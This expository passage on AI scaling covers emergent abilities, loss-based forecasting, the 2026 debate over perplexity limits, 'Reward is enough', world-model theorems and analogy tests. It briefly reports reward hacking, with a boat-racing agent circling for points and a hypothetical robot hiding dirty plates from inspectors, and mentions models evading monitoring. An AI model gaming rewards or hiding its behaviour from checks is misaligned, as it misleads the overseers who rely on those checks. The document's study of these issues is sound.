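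Developers also often ignore the 20-token rule, because it minimises only the cost of training, and a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, more than ninety times the recommended ratio.

### Jumps in ability and the choice of metric

None of these formulas includes translation or arithmetic. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported 137 abilities that emerged suddenly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) recounts that scores stayed near chance until models reached a certain scale and then rose far above it, so nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the trend from small models.

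Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must be right, and errors at different steps are independent. A model that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability p¹⁰. A per-step accuracy of 0.60 gives 0.6% on the whole task, 0.80 gives 11%, 0.90 gives 35% and 0.95 gives 60%. As the model improves steadily at each step, its score on the whole task stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

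A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model with a per-step accuracy of 0.60 has a 55% chance of solving none of a hundred such problems, so its makers might conclude that it lacks the ability.

Multiple-choice tests can have a similar effect. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and a wrong one 36%, it scores nothing. If the two numbers were swapped, it would get full marks, though its probabilities would have barely changed. Schaeffer's team found that over 92% of the claimed jumps on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, occurred under two scoring rules, one for multiple-choice questions and one that required an exact match with the right answer. When they scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how close each answer was to the correct string of digits, the improvement was smooth. They also made image networks' abilities appear to jump by choosing a strict enough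 metric.

The argument is convincing for many of the curves, but the jumps still matter. Someone who needs a working program cares about the score on the whole task, and that score does rise quickly.

### What the choice of metric leaves unexplained

Some jumps in ability still appear when researchers change the metric. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared language models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. On several tests of knowledge and mathematics, models of all sizes scored at the level of guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The pattern held under a metric that gives credit for small changes in probability. However, Berti and colleagues find that the link between loss and ability can break down completely when the test is out-of-distribution, so a loss threshold on familiar material is a poor guide to what a model will do with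 unfamiliar material.

A smooth curve of average performance can also hide a jump in individual networks. Berti and colleagues point to evidence that when networks differ only in the random numbers they start with, some learn a task and others fail, with few in between. As networks get larger, more of them succeed, so the average rises gradually.

A smaller network may miss something that a larger one learns because it has had too little practice, but the scaling law suggests that more practice isn't always enough. With unlimited text, the 1-billion-parameter model in the table above would reach a loss of 1.69 + 0.35 = 2.04. That is lower than the 10-billion-parameter model's 2.13, but still higher than the 100-billion-parameter model's 1.91. If the law held that far, no amount of text would close the gap. Huang and colleagues make this argument more generally, but they acknowledge that the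 law may not hold for unlimited data, so they looked for a cause in networks simple enough to analyse.

Huang and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of 32 tasks, some much rarer than others. Each task depends on features that vary in importance, and a network of width N can hold N features in total. They proved that the best network keeps the N features with the highest utility, which is a feature's importance multiplied by how often its task appears.

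Suppose, for example, that one task makes up 95% of the data and another makes up 5%, and that the features of each task have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on. The common task's first five features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04. The rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05, which puts it fifth overall. A network of width four learns nothing about the rare task, however long it trains. A network of width five learns the rare task's main feature and removes 61% of the error on that task, but this reduces the total error by only 3% of its value before training. An ability can therefore go from absent to mostly present while the overall loss hardly changes, and the jump need not be an artifact of how the ability is scored.

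In practice, models train on small batches of data, which adds another difficulty. When a batch contains the rare task, even a small network learns something about it, but updates from the common tasks then erase that gain before the rare task appears again. Huang and colleagues observed this when they withheld the rare task for 1,280 steps at a time. Wider networks had enough room to learn the common tasks almost fully. The little error that remained on those tasks produced only small updates, which did not disturb the features learned for the rare task.

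The effect also appears in language models. Huang and colleagues added new tasks, at controlled frequencies, to the pretraining text of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. Among the simple networks, the small ones had enough capacity to learn any one of the tasks, but failed to learn some when the tasks competed for that capacity. Developers might therefore get some of the benefits of a larger model by making useful but rare material more common in the training data.

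Berti and colleagues follow David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who argue that emergence requires a simpler mechanism inside the network that explains the new behaviour. They would look for this mechanism instead of relying on performance curves. Neither a jump nor a smooth rise in scores shows whether such a mechanism exists, and nobody has checked for one behind most of Wei's 137 abilities.

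### Predicting large models from small ones

To forecast an ability, developers need a quantity that changes smoothly. The negative logarithm of the success rate often works, because it turns the product of ten steps into a sum:

$$-\ln\left(p^{10}\right) = 10 \times (-\ln p)$$

For per-step accuracies of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 this gives 2.23, 1.05 and 0.51. The number roughly halves each time the error per step halves, so the first two values would have allowed a good guess at the third. OpenAI used the same idea for GPT-4 in 2023. It predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, and GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems, excluding the fifteen hardest, from runs with at most a thousandth.

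Performance on hard problems is difficult to forecast because small models almost never solve them. A success rate of 0.6% looks like zero unless the model makes many attempts. PassUntil, one of the remedies that Berti and colleagues list, has a model keep trying until it succeeds. At 0.6% this takes about 165 attempts on average, and the count gives a usable estimate of the rate. Another method, FLP, predicts loss from computation and then ability from loss.

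All these methods need some trace of the ability in the small models. In the two-task example, networks of width one to four all score the same on the rare task, and repeating the test wouldn't reveal a trend. Someone who knew every feature's utility could still predict that the score would improve at width five. Those utilities are available for a designed experiment, but nobody has them for the internet's text, or even a list of the tasks.

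### Does falling loss measure growing intelligence?

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using loss itself as a common measure of AI progress. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that modern AI mostly harnesses intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data, so progress should be tracked by how well the compressor predicts. His measure is perplexity, which is another way of writing the average loss per token, L, calculated with natural logarithms:

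$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L} $$

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that after "I" a model gives "really" a probability of 1/8, then "like" 1/2 and "chocolate" 1/4. The average loss, L, is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Published charts usually show L, labelled "log-perplexity".

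*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki's case rests on the belief that surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression. Perplexity is also practical because it doesn't run out of hard questions as benchmarks do, and a developer can calculate it for any model that assigns probabilities to text.

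Along with the proposal, OpenAI released the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these losses for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

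thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, and concludes that the company's progress in that time came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration in the best scores on its capability index to April 2024, during that same period. Epoch's index covers the whole industry, so the comparison is loose, but the acceleration is hard to explain if pretraining loss is the main driver of ability.

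The fast year can be read in several ways. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements together, which would make the steep fall a one-time catch-up. thezvi also reports a worry that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI split text into tokens after GPT-4. Another worry thezvi reports, from the philosopher Toby Ord, is that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample was small.

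Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, replied for the company on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining, but says it doesn't measure anything that reinforcement learning adds afterwards. As evidence, he compares OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. The scores below come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), and the losses from 极客慢生活's column *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026).

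| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Scores rose from 130 to 140 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with hardly any change in loss.

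The table also gives Pachocki some support. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without long reasoning, and the one with the lower loss scores ten points higher. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 with a much lower loss and a much higher capability score than the company's best public model. Better prediction therefore seems to go with greater ability, but other training can raise ability by at least as much. This favours the broad scaling claim over the strong one. The same report adds that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, well below what people outside the company usually assumed. Lower loss can come from better methods and data as well as from more computation.

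Loss is harder to compare between companies than between one company's models. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. If two models each have a total loss of 1.2 on a word, the one that treats the word as one token has a loss of 1.2 per token, while the one that splits it in two averages 0.6, though it predicts the word no better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments were easy.

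Deliberate manipulation is a more serious problem if a limit depends on loss. Kaplan argues that a developer could change its training to make a model's loss look worse without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model could assign zero probability to every token containing the letter Z. It could still be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter. Inspectors would notice this, but they might miss a subtler change.

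Kaplan also fears that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. He would track a model's capability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would still be worth having, though other ways of slowing development would be better. They also find it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher.

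Pachocki had acknowledged several of these weaknesses, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the failure to account for later training. Extending the recent trend, he expects more transformative abilities when OpenAI's log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of roughly 2. He doesn't know what those abilities will be, and he thinks developers may not be testing for them yet.

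## Why might learning to act lead to general intelligence?

A system that only predicts has no basis for choosing one action over another. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward is enough* that learning to choose actions well could by itself produce general intelligence. They define intelligence as a flexible ability to achieve goals, and they think a single number, the reward, can express a very wide range of goals. Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, is a co-author.

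"Reward is Enough" gives the example of a squirrel whose only reward is a full stomach. To stay fed, it has to tell good nuts from bad ones, pick them up, decide where to bury them, remember the places, and bluff about those places when a rival might steal the nuts. Nobody has to set perception, planning, memory and social skill as separate targets, because all of them help the squirrel eat. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness has a reason to learn language, since listening to the household helps it predict the next mess. Even maximizing a reward of one point for each round pebble collected could eventually require understanding tides, persuading people to help, and setting up a company to collect pebbles.

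The argument depends on two assumptions, that only an agent with many abilities can earn a high reward in its world and that trial and error will produce those abilities. The first is close to true by definition, because if nothing can do well in a world without memory, then whatever does well there has a memory. The second is much less certain, and Silver and colleagues call it a conjecture. They don't guarantee that learning will take a feasible amount of experience, and they allow that a good agent might need algorithms nobody has discovered yet. Their thesis is therefore weaker than the broad scaling claim that no new principle is needed.

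Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), calls the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and objects that the paper repeats its claim instead of offering specific evidence. McGill University course slides present the paper more modestly, as a thought experiment. *What's Next if Reward is Enough?* (2023) finds the idea interesting but asks which learning algorithm the agent should use, what the reward should be, and how the agent could quickly apply what it has learned to new tasks.

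Critics also ask which environments are rich enough. Silver and colleagues reply that the details of the environment matter little, since a human brain acquires sophisticated abilities in any culture. But evolution has already shaped every human brain at birth. The paper notes that a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn. If we count evolution as part of the training, a human adult's abilities come from an enormous amount of experience.

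A rich environment may also contain an easy way to earn reward. Transformer describes an early OpenAI experiment in which agents in a boat-racing game could score points by hitting targets along the course. They drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A kitchen robot whose reward depends on occasional inspections might also learn to hide the dirty plates. We can expect reward to produce broad ability only where no simpler behavior earns as much.

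### What a capable agent must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve many goals must have learned a model of how its environment works. This world model is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability, P. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. A goal is a chain of subgoals, each of which the agent must reach now, at the next step or eventually. The number of subgoals in the chain is its depth, n. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or to find an engineer and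 report the fault.

Because outcomes depend on chance, even the best possible agent will sometimes fail. The theorem therefore defines an agent's failure rate, δ, relative to the best possible agent. On every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest achievable probability. If the best possible robot would achieve a goal 80% of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

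Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can calculate an estimate, P̂, of every transition probability. The error is at most

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is the square root of 0.5/9, or about 0.24, at depth 11, and the square root of 0.5/90, or about 0.07, at depth 101. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9, which may do only a tenth as well as the best, has the same bound of 0.07 at depth 901, so even poor agents must have learned a lot if they can handle long enough chains.

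### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

The proof relies on either-or goals. Suppose a robot is in a room with a red button, a blue button and a sticky door that opens on half of all pushes. The robot must press one button and then push the door five times. If it presses red, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it presses blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. The first press commits the robot to one option. Pressing the button is one subgoal, and each push adds two, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for the outcome, so five pushes give a depth of 11.

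| k | Chance of success after red | Chance of success after blue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% |
| 1 | 19% | 81% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 81% | 19% |
| 4 | 97% | 3% |

A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 may choose the worse button only if that button's chance of success is at least 90% of the better button's. It must therefore press blue when k is 0 or 1 and red when k is 3 or 4, but it may press either when k is 2. As k rises, it switches from blue to red at 2 or 3. Dividing by the five pushes gives an estimate of 0.4 or 0.6, which is within 0.1 of the true probability. With fifty pushes (a depth of 101), it must switch at 25, and the estimate is exactly right. The theorem's bounds of 0.24 and 0.07 are looser because the formula has to hold for every probability and failure rate.

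This method can miss rare events. If the door opened on only 1% of pushes, it would stay shut through all fifty pushes about 61% of the time, so the robot would press red even when k is 0. A robot in a room where the door never opened would make the same choices. Richens and colleagues conclude that an imperfect agent, or one limited to goals of a certain depth, need not have learned about the least likely transitions.

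An agent that cares only about the next step need not have learned how likely each action is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that even if the agent is perfect at reaching one-step goals, we can't use its choices to narrow down any of these probabilities. The agent only has to know which action is best. For example, it will push a door rather than pull it if pushing works 90% of the time and pulling 50%, but also if pushing works 2% of the time and pulling 1%.

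They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents had learned from random wandering, and all of them failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't apply to them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became competent at deeper goals. This suggests the result doesn't depend on the strict assumption of competence at every goal, at least in a very small world.

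### Chance, hidden states and uneven ability

The original proof covers agents that never choose at random and always see the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions, but its result requires a failure rate below one half. This is because an agent that tossed a coin to choose a button would always do at least half as well as the best agent, yet we could learn nothing about the door from its choices. The error bound is also looser. For the door that opens half the time and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is about 0.12 with fifty pushes and about 0.59 with five. A bound of 0.59 is useless, because guessing 0.5 can never be wrong by more than 0.5.

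An agent must have learned even about states it can't see, and this result holds because the goals have no deadline. After pressing a button, even a blind robot can move at random until it has pushed the door the required number of times. Only the first press requires knowledge. The goal depends on how often the door actually opens, so the robot can succeed without knowing it has. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if speed mattered. It would also fail if the goals referred to what the agent observes, because in a world where every state looks the same, an agent could be perfect at such goals without knowing how the world works.

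An agent may also have to work out which environment it is in. Imagine two houses with identical hallways, but with the kitchen on the left in one and on the right in the other. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent that does well in both houses must have different memories when it reaches the hallway, and calculates how different. Suppose that a wrong turn loses the agent ten points, it always passes through the hallway, and its average score is within one point of the best possible. If we ignore any penalty for delay, the memories from the two houses must differ by at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

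Such a memory could be as simple as a note that reads "turn left", without a map of the house. To show that someone could recover the local transition probabilities from the memory, Yamin and colleagues have to assume that the memory is also good enough to predict how well each action would do on a range of one-step test goals.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question the assumption that one failure rate can cover all goals. They prove that if an imperfect agent chooses its actions by the current state and never at random, then for any failure rate below 1, it does worse than that rate on some deep enough goal. Small shortfalls can compound, so an agent that does 99% as well as possible on one step does less than 1% as well as possible on a chain of 500 such steps. We should therefore expect a real agent to know some parts of its world much better than others.

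Lu and colleagues check an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. In a maze of 625 cells, they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the check, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door, but it often got stuck in loops when its task was to write on the paper. To run the check, the tester must already know the true probabilities. The agents also planned with a stored model from the start, so the experiments don't show that an agent without one would acquire one.

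### What the theorem leaves unexplained

The theorem starts with an agent that already succeeds at many goals and shows what information the agent must have. It doesn't show that training on reward will produce such an agent, or how long that would take, so it doesn't explain how generality emerges. Richens and colleagues suggest that training on a variety of simple tasks might push an agent to learn a world model, which could then support tasks it never trained on. The proof gives this idea some support because it needs only a small set of simple goals, but it applies only to agents that are already trained. The theorem also implies that producing a general agent is at least as hard as producing an accurate model of its world, so no training method could guarantee success at long tasks in a domain too complex or unpredictable to model.

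"Contain" also has a weak meaning here. Suppose the robot has a printed list of which button to press for each value of k. An observer could work out the door's probability from the robot's choices, but the robot would only be looking up answers. This is the same problem as telling a table of sums from a rule for adding. Limited memory would favour a compact model over a separate list for every goal, but the theorem doesn't rule out lists. Researchers have to examine a network's internal activity to find out whether it uses a model, as some have done with networks trained on board games.

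Zhu (2026) makes a similar distinction in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. An agent can learn to act without an explicit world model, although acting well often requires it to capture the relevant parts of the environment implicitly.

### One algorithm, separate players

DeepMind's AlphaZero is the best-known example of a system that learned from reward without human examples. Its reward was zero until the end of a game, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Silver and colleagues point out that earlier Go researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and struggled to combine the solutions. AlphaZero learned all three together. It found new openings, accounted for how battles in different parts of the board affected each other, and played safe when it was ahead. The same algorithm also learned chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

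However, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The chess network played about 44 million games against itself and can't play Go. In Chollet's terms, the training procedure was fairly general, but each finished network was a narrow skill program. This doesn't contradict the thesis of *Reward is enough*, since winning at chess requires only chess skill. But it means superhuman skill in one environment isn't evidence that the environment is rich enough to produce general intelligence.

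DeepMind also gave AlphaZero the rules of each game, so it could look ahead using a perfect model of what every move would do. Most agents lack this advantage. AlphaZero's successor MuZero, from 2019, had to learn its own model and still matched AlphaZero's strength at chess, shogi and Go.

### Training on many generated tasks

In 2021 DeepMind trained agents in a much more varied environment called XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world in which software generates the landscapes, objects and goals of the games. A goal might be to stand near a purple cube or stay out of an opponent's sight. The most advanced agents trained on millions of tasks, and the training system kept choosing ones that were neither too easy nor too hard for them. These agents could then earn some reward on nearly all the new tasks the software generated for testing. They could also take part in hand-designed games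 they hadn't trained on, including hide and seek and capture the flag. When they didn't know what to do, they often experimented with the objects until something worked.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, presented in 2023, learned to do this more systematically. Its tasks had hidden rules, such as two objects turning into a third when they touched. The agent got several attempts at each task. Its parameters stayed fixed throughout, so any improvement had to come from what it remembered of earlier attempts. On unfamiliar tasks it could work out the rules within a few minutes, about as quickly as human players. It did better with a larger network, a longer memory and a larger pool of training tasks.

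After training, each AlphaZero network could play only its own game, but the Adaptive Agent could still acquire new skills. Training with reward had taught it how to learn, an ability that the interactive ARC games also test. But all of its tasks came from one generator, XLand, and shared the same physics and the same few kinds of objects and rules, so its quick learning there doesn't show that it would learn quickly elsewhere.

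Kinetix, which researchers at Oxford released in 2024, generates tens of millions of tasks in a simple two-dimensional physics simulator and trains an agent on them using only reward. The agent solved some hand-designed tasks it had never seen, and with further training it learned others faster than an agent trained from scratch. DeepMind's SIMA 2, from 2025, instead starts with the company's language model Gemini and learns to act in commercial video games. It can follow instructions in games it didn't train on, and it improves by practising tasks that Gemini sets and scores. Much of SIMA 2's breadth comes from text, so its success is better evidence for the broad scaling claim than for the idea that reward is enough.

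### Experience or human text?

Silver and Sutton think text is the wrong foundation for intelligence that goes beyond what people already know. *Reward is enough* argues that learning from a fixed dataset can solve only problems whose solutions are already largely in the data. A large record of squirrels collecting nuts, for example, is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. An agent that acts can discover the most serious gaps in its knowledge, test its guesses and practise on the problem it currently faces. It can also find behaviour that earns more reward than any in the data.

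Silver and Sutton's 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, applies this argument to language models. They say that the most useful human data in mathematics, coding and science will soon run out. A model rewarded according to human opinion also can't learn to prefer an idea that its judges underrate. Silver and Sutton propose that agents learn over months or years from the measurable results of their actions, such as a student's exam results or the level of carbon dioxide in the air. They point out that a system trained three hundred years ago to imitate human reasoning would have thought in terms of Newton's mechanics. To get further, it would have had to make predictions, run experiments and learn from the results.

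One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematical proofs. Although it started with about a hundred thousand human-written proofs, it generated about a hundred million more by working with a proof checker, so most of its training material came from experience.

The main difficulty with learning to act from scratch is the amount of practice it takes. Zhu warns that trial and error may require a prohibitive amount, and that the real world seldom lets an agent practice easily and start over after a mistake. According to Transformer, Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation, while Florida requires 50 hours of supervised practice from a new driver. The comparison is unfair to the machine because a teenager has already spent years learning to see and move, but the gap is still very large. Board games and formal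 mathematics avoid the problem because a computer can easily play a game or check a proof millions of times.

Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence to pursue this approach, but the company doesn't have a product yet. Transformer notes that what AlphaZero learned about chess wouldn't automatically help it fold a protein, but the same way of learning might work for both. The best evidence for Silver's position would be a system that learned from reward alone and became broadly capable, but so far the systems with the broadest abilities were all first trained on human text.

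## What behaviour would show abstraction rather than recall?

A perfect score on familiar questions can come from a stored table, a shortcut or the intended rule, as with the three-digit sums earlier. For a language model, it is often unclear which questions are familiar. Kearns describes how test questions end up in training data (contamination), which lets a model score well from memory. Kearns also cites studies where paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, changed scores drastically. Such edits don't affect how to reach the answer, so a model that used the intended rule should score about the same.

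Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, recommend two kinds of test. In the first, the tester keeps the rule but changes everything else, and the system's answers should still follow the rule. In the second, the tester changes only the rule, and the answers should change to match. A system has to pass both, because one that always applied the same habit could pass the first.

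### Six signs and how to fake them

In the 1980s Douglas Hofstadter proposed a kind of puzzle that makes the signs of abstraction easy to see. If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet.

Someone who has grasped this rule can apply it to things other than letters, changing Monday Tuesday Wednesday to Monday Tuesday Thursday. But lists of days are common online, and a model could have memorised how they continue. A better test gives the model an ordering that nobody has used before. *Reasoning or Reciting?*, by Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), took a similar approach to arithmetic by asking for sums in base 9, where carrying starts at nine instead of ten, so 47 + 35 is 83 rather than 82. GPT-4 and the other models tested did better than chance on most of the altered tasks but worse than on the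 normal versions, which suggests that they combine general procedures with habits tied to the usual conditions.

Learning a rule from one or two examples is another sign of abstraction, but the examples may only select a rule the model already has. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested two small models on puzzles in which either the last letter moved forward or the first letter moved back. With two examples, both models solved most of the forward puzzles. On the backward puzzles, one of them, Gemma, produced the correct new first letter only 23.6% of the time, though it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly. The rules are mirror images, so the examples seem to help most with a rule the model already handles well. Testers can reduce this problem by inventing a rule for the test.

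A system that has a rule for each of two changes should also be able to combine the rules. For example, if the letters come in pairs, i i j j k k l l should become i i j j k k m m. Success means little if the training data contained the same combination, so the tester has to keep it out of that data and check that the system knows each rule separately. Abreu and colleagues did this in their invented-world experiment, using facts instead of rules.

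Longer cases can test for abstraction, but only if length makes the task harder. Sorting more letters or adding numbers with more digits takes more work, but moving the last letter of a string forward takes no more work with twenty letters than with four. Failure on a longer case is ambiguous, since a person who knows how to add can still lose track of a forty-digit sum.

We can also ask the model to state the rule. It might correctly answer "The last letter moves forward one place" by repeating text from a puzzle book, while using some other method to produce its letters. To check, we need cases where the stated rule and other plausible rules give different answers.

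The sixth sign is revising the rule when the evidence changes. The example a b c d → a b c e also fits the rule "change the last letter to e", which turns i j k l into i j k e. A second example, p q r s → p q r t, contradicts that rule. Kim and Kim point out that a system that drops its first rule because of such evidence can look the same as one that keeps guessing until something works. They recommend fixing the number of attempts and checking that the system changes the part of its hypothesis that the new evidence contradicts, rather than making random changes.

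### The dispute over letter strings

In 2023 these puzzles became central to a dispute about language models. The models involved are long out of date, but the arguments still apply to newer ones. In *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023) gave GPT-3 a new set of letter strings with six kinds of change: adding the next letter, changing the last letter to the one after it in the alphabet, changing the first letter to the one before it, removing a repeated letter, replacing a letter that was out of place, and sorting. Some problems also required applying a change in letters to something else. For example, if a b c becomes a b d, then cold cool warm should become cold cool hot.

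GPT-3 did better overall than 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Problem types that were hard for the students also tended to be hard for GPT-3, with a correlation of 0.7. Nobody had trained GPT-3 for this task, so Webb and colleagues concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged. GPT-3 did worse when they wrote the problems as full sentences, but it still scored within the students' range.

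Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 was reciting its training data. They scrambled the alphabet, made the letters move further, and found that GPT-3 did poorly. Here is one of their problems, with an equivalent in the normal alphabet:

| Alphabet | Example | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, from a to z | a b c d → a b c f | i j k l → ? | i j k n |
| Scrambled, with the runs k w b f z t and q a h v g m | q a h v → q a h m | k w b f → ? | k w b t |

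In both rows, the last letter moves forward two places. In the scrambled alphabet, f is followed by z and then t, so f becomes t. Knowing the normal alphabet doesn't help in the second row and can mislead.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested this more systematically in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and kept to movements of one place. Across all the alphabets, people solved 75% of the problems, compared with 49% for GPT-3, 45% for GPT-4 and 35% for GPT-3.5. People did about equally well however strange the alphabet was. The models did worse with scrambled alphabets than with the normal one, and worse still with symbols.

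The models' errors also differed from people's. People's wrong answers fitted some other consistent rule, such as "change the last letter to e", 39% of the time, compared with 22% for GPT-4 and 6% for GPT-3. The models also made mistakes that very few people made, such as going back to the normal alphabet.

In a longer study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell also used grids of digits with one square left blank. GPT-4 got 81% right when the blank was always in the bottom right corner, but 48% when it could be anywhere, although it could still say where the blank was. People scored 72% and 77% respectively. Yet replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected GPT-4, so it was sensitive to some surface changes and not others. In the story analogies from Webb's original study, GPT-4 had to choose which of two stories matched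 a third. It chose correctly in 16 of 18 cases when the right story came first, but in 11 of 18 when it came second.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the scrambled alphabets had mostly tested counting. To solve the problem in the table, a model has to work out that m comes two places after v in an unfamiliar list. GPT-4 could correctly say how far apart two letters were only 10.8% of the time, and it solved 21.7% of the scrambled puzzles. A version that could write and run its own code solved about as many puzzles as people did, but only 22.5% when told not to run code.

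A 2024 preprint of the reply shows how the code helped. For the problem in the table, GPT-4 wrote a short program that gave the positions of q a h v as 12, 13, 14, 15 and of q a h m as 12, 13, 14, 17. It then noted that the last letter had moved two places, and applied the same change to k w b f. Nobody had told it to convert letters into positions. The results were almost the same with a new scrambled alphabet, so GPT-4 was probably not recalling published problems. On one type of problem, it got nine out of ten wrong because it didn't use code to measure the gap and assumed it was one place.

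The reply is convincing about the two-step problems. The program only looked up positions, so GPT-4 still had to find the pattern in them. But difficulty with counting explains Lewis and Mitchell's results less well, because their puzzles needed only the next or previous letter. In a separate check, GPT-4 named those letters correctly almost every time, even in scrambled alphabets.

By late 2026 the best models had largely solved these puzzles. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five models on 1,200 problems each in a scrambled alphabet. GPT-5.4 got 99% of the one-step problems and 97% of the two-step problems right, and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 got 91% and 85%. People in Webb's 2025 study averaged 51.5% on the two-step problems. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 did worse than that, falling from 59% on one-step problems to 30% on two-step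 problems.

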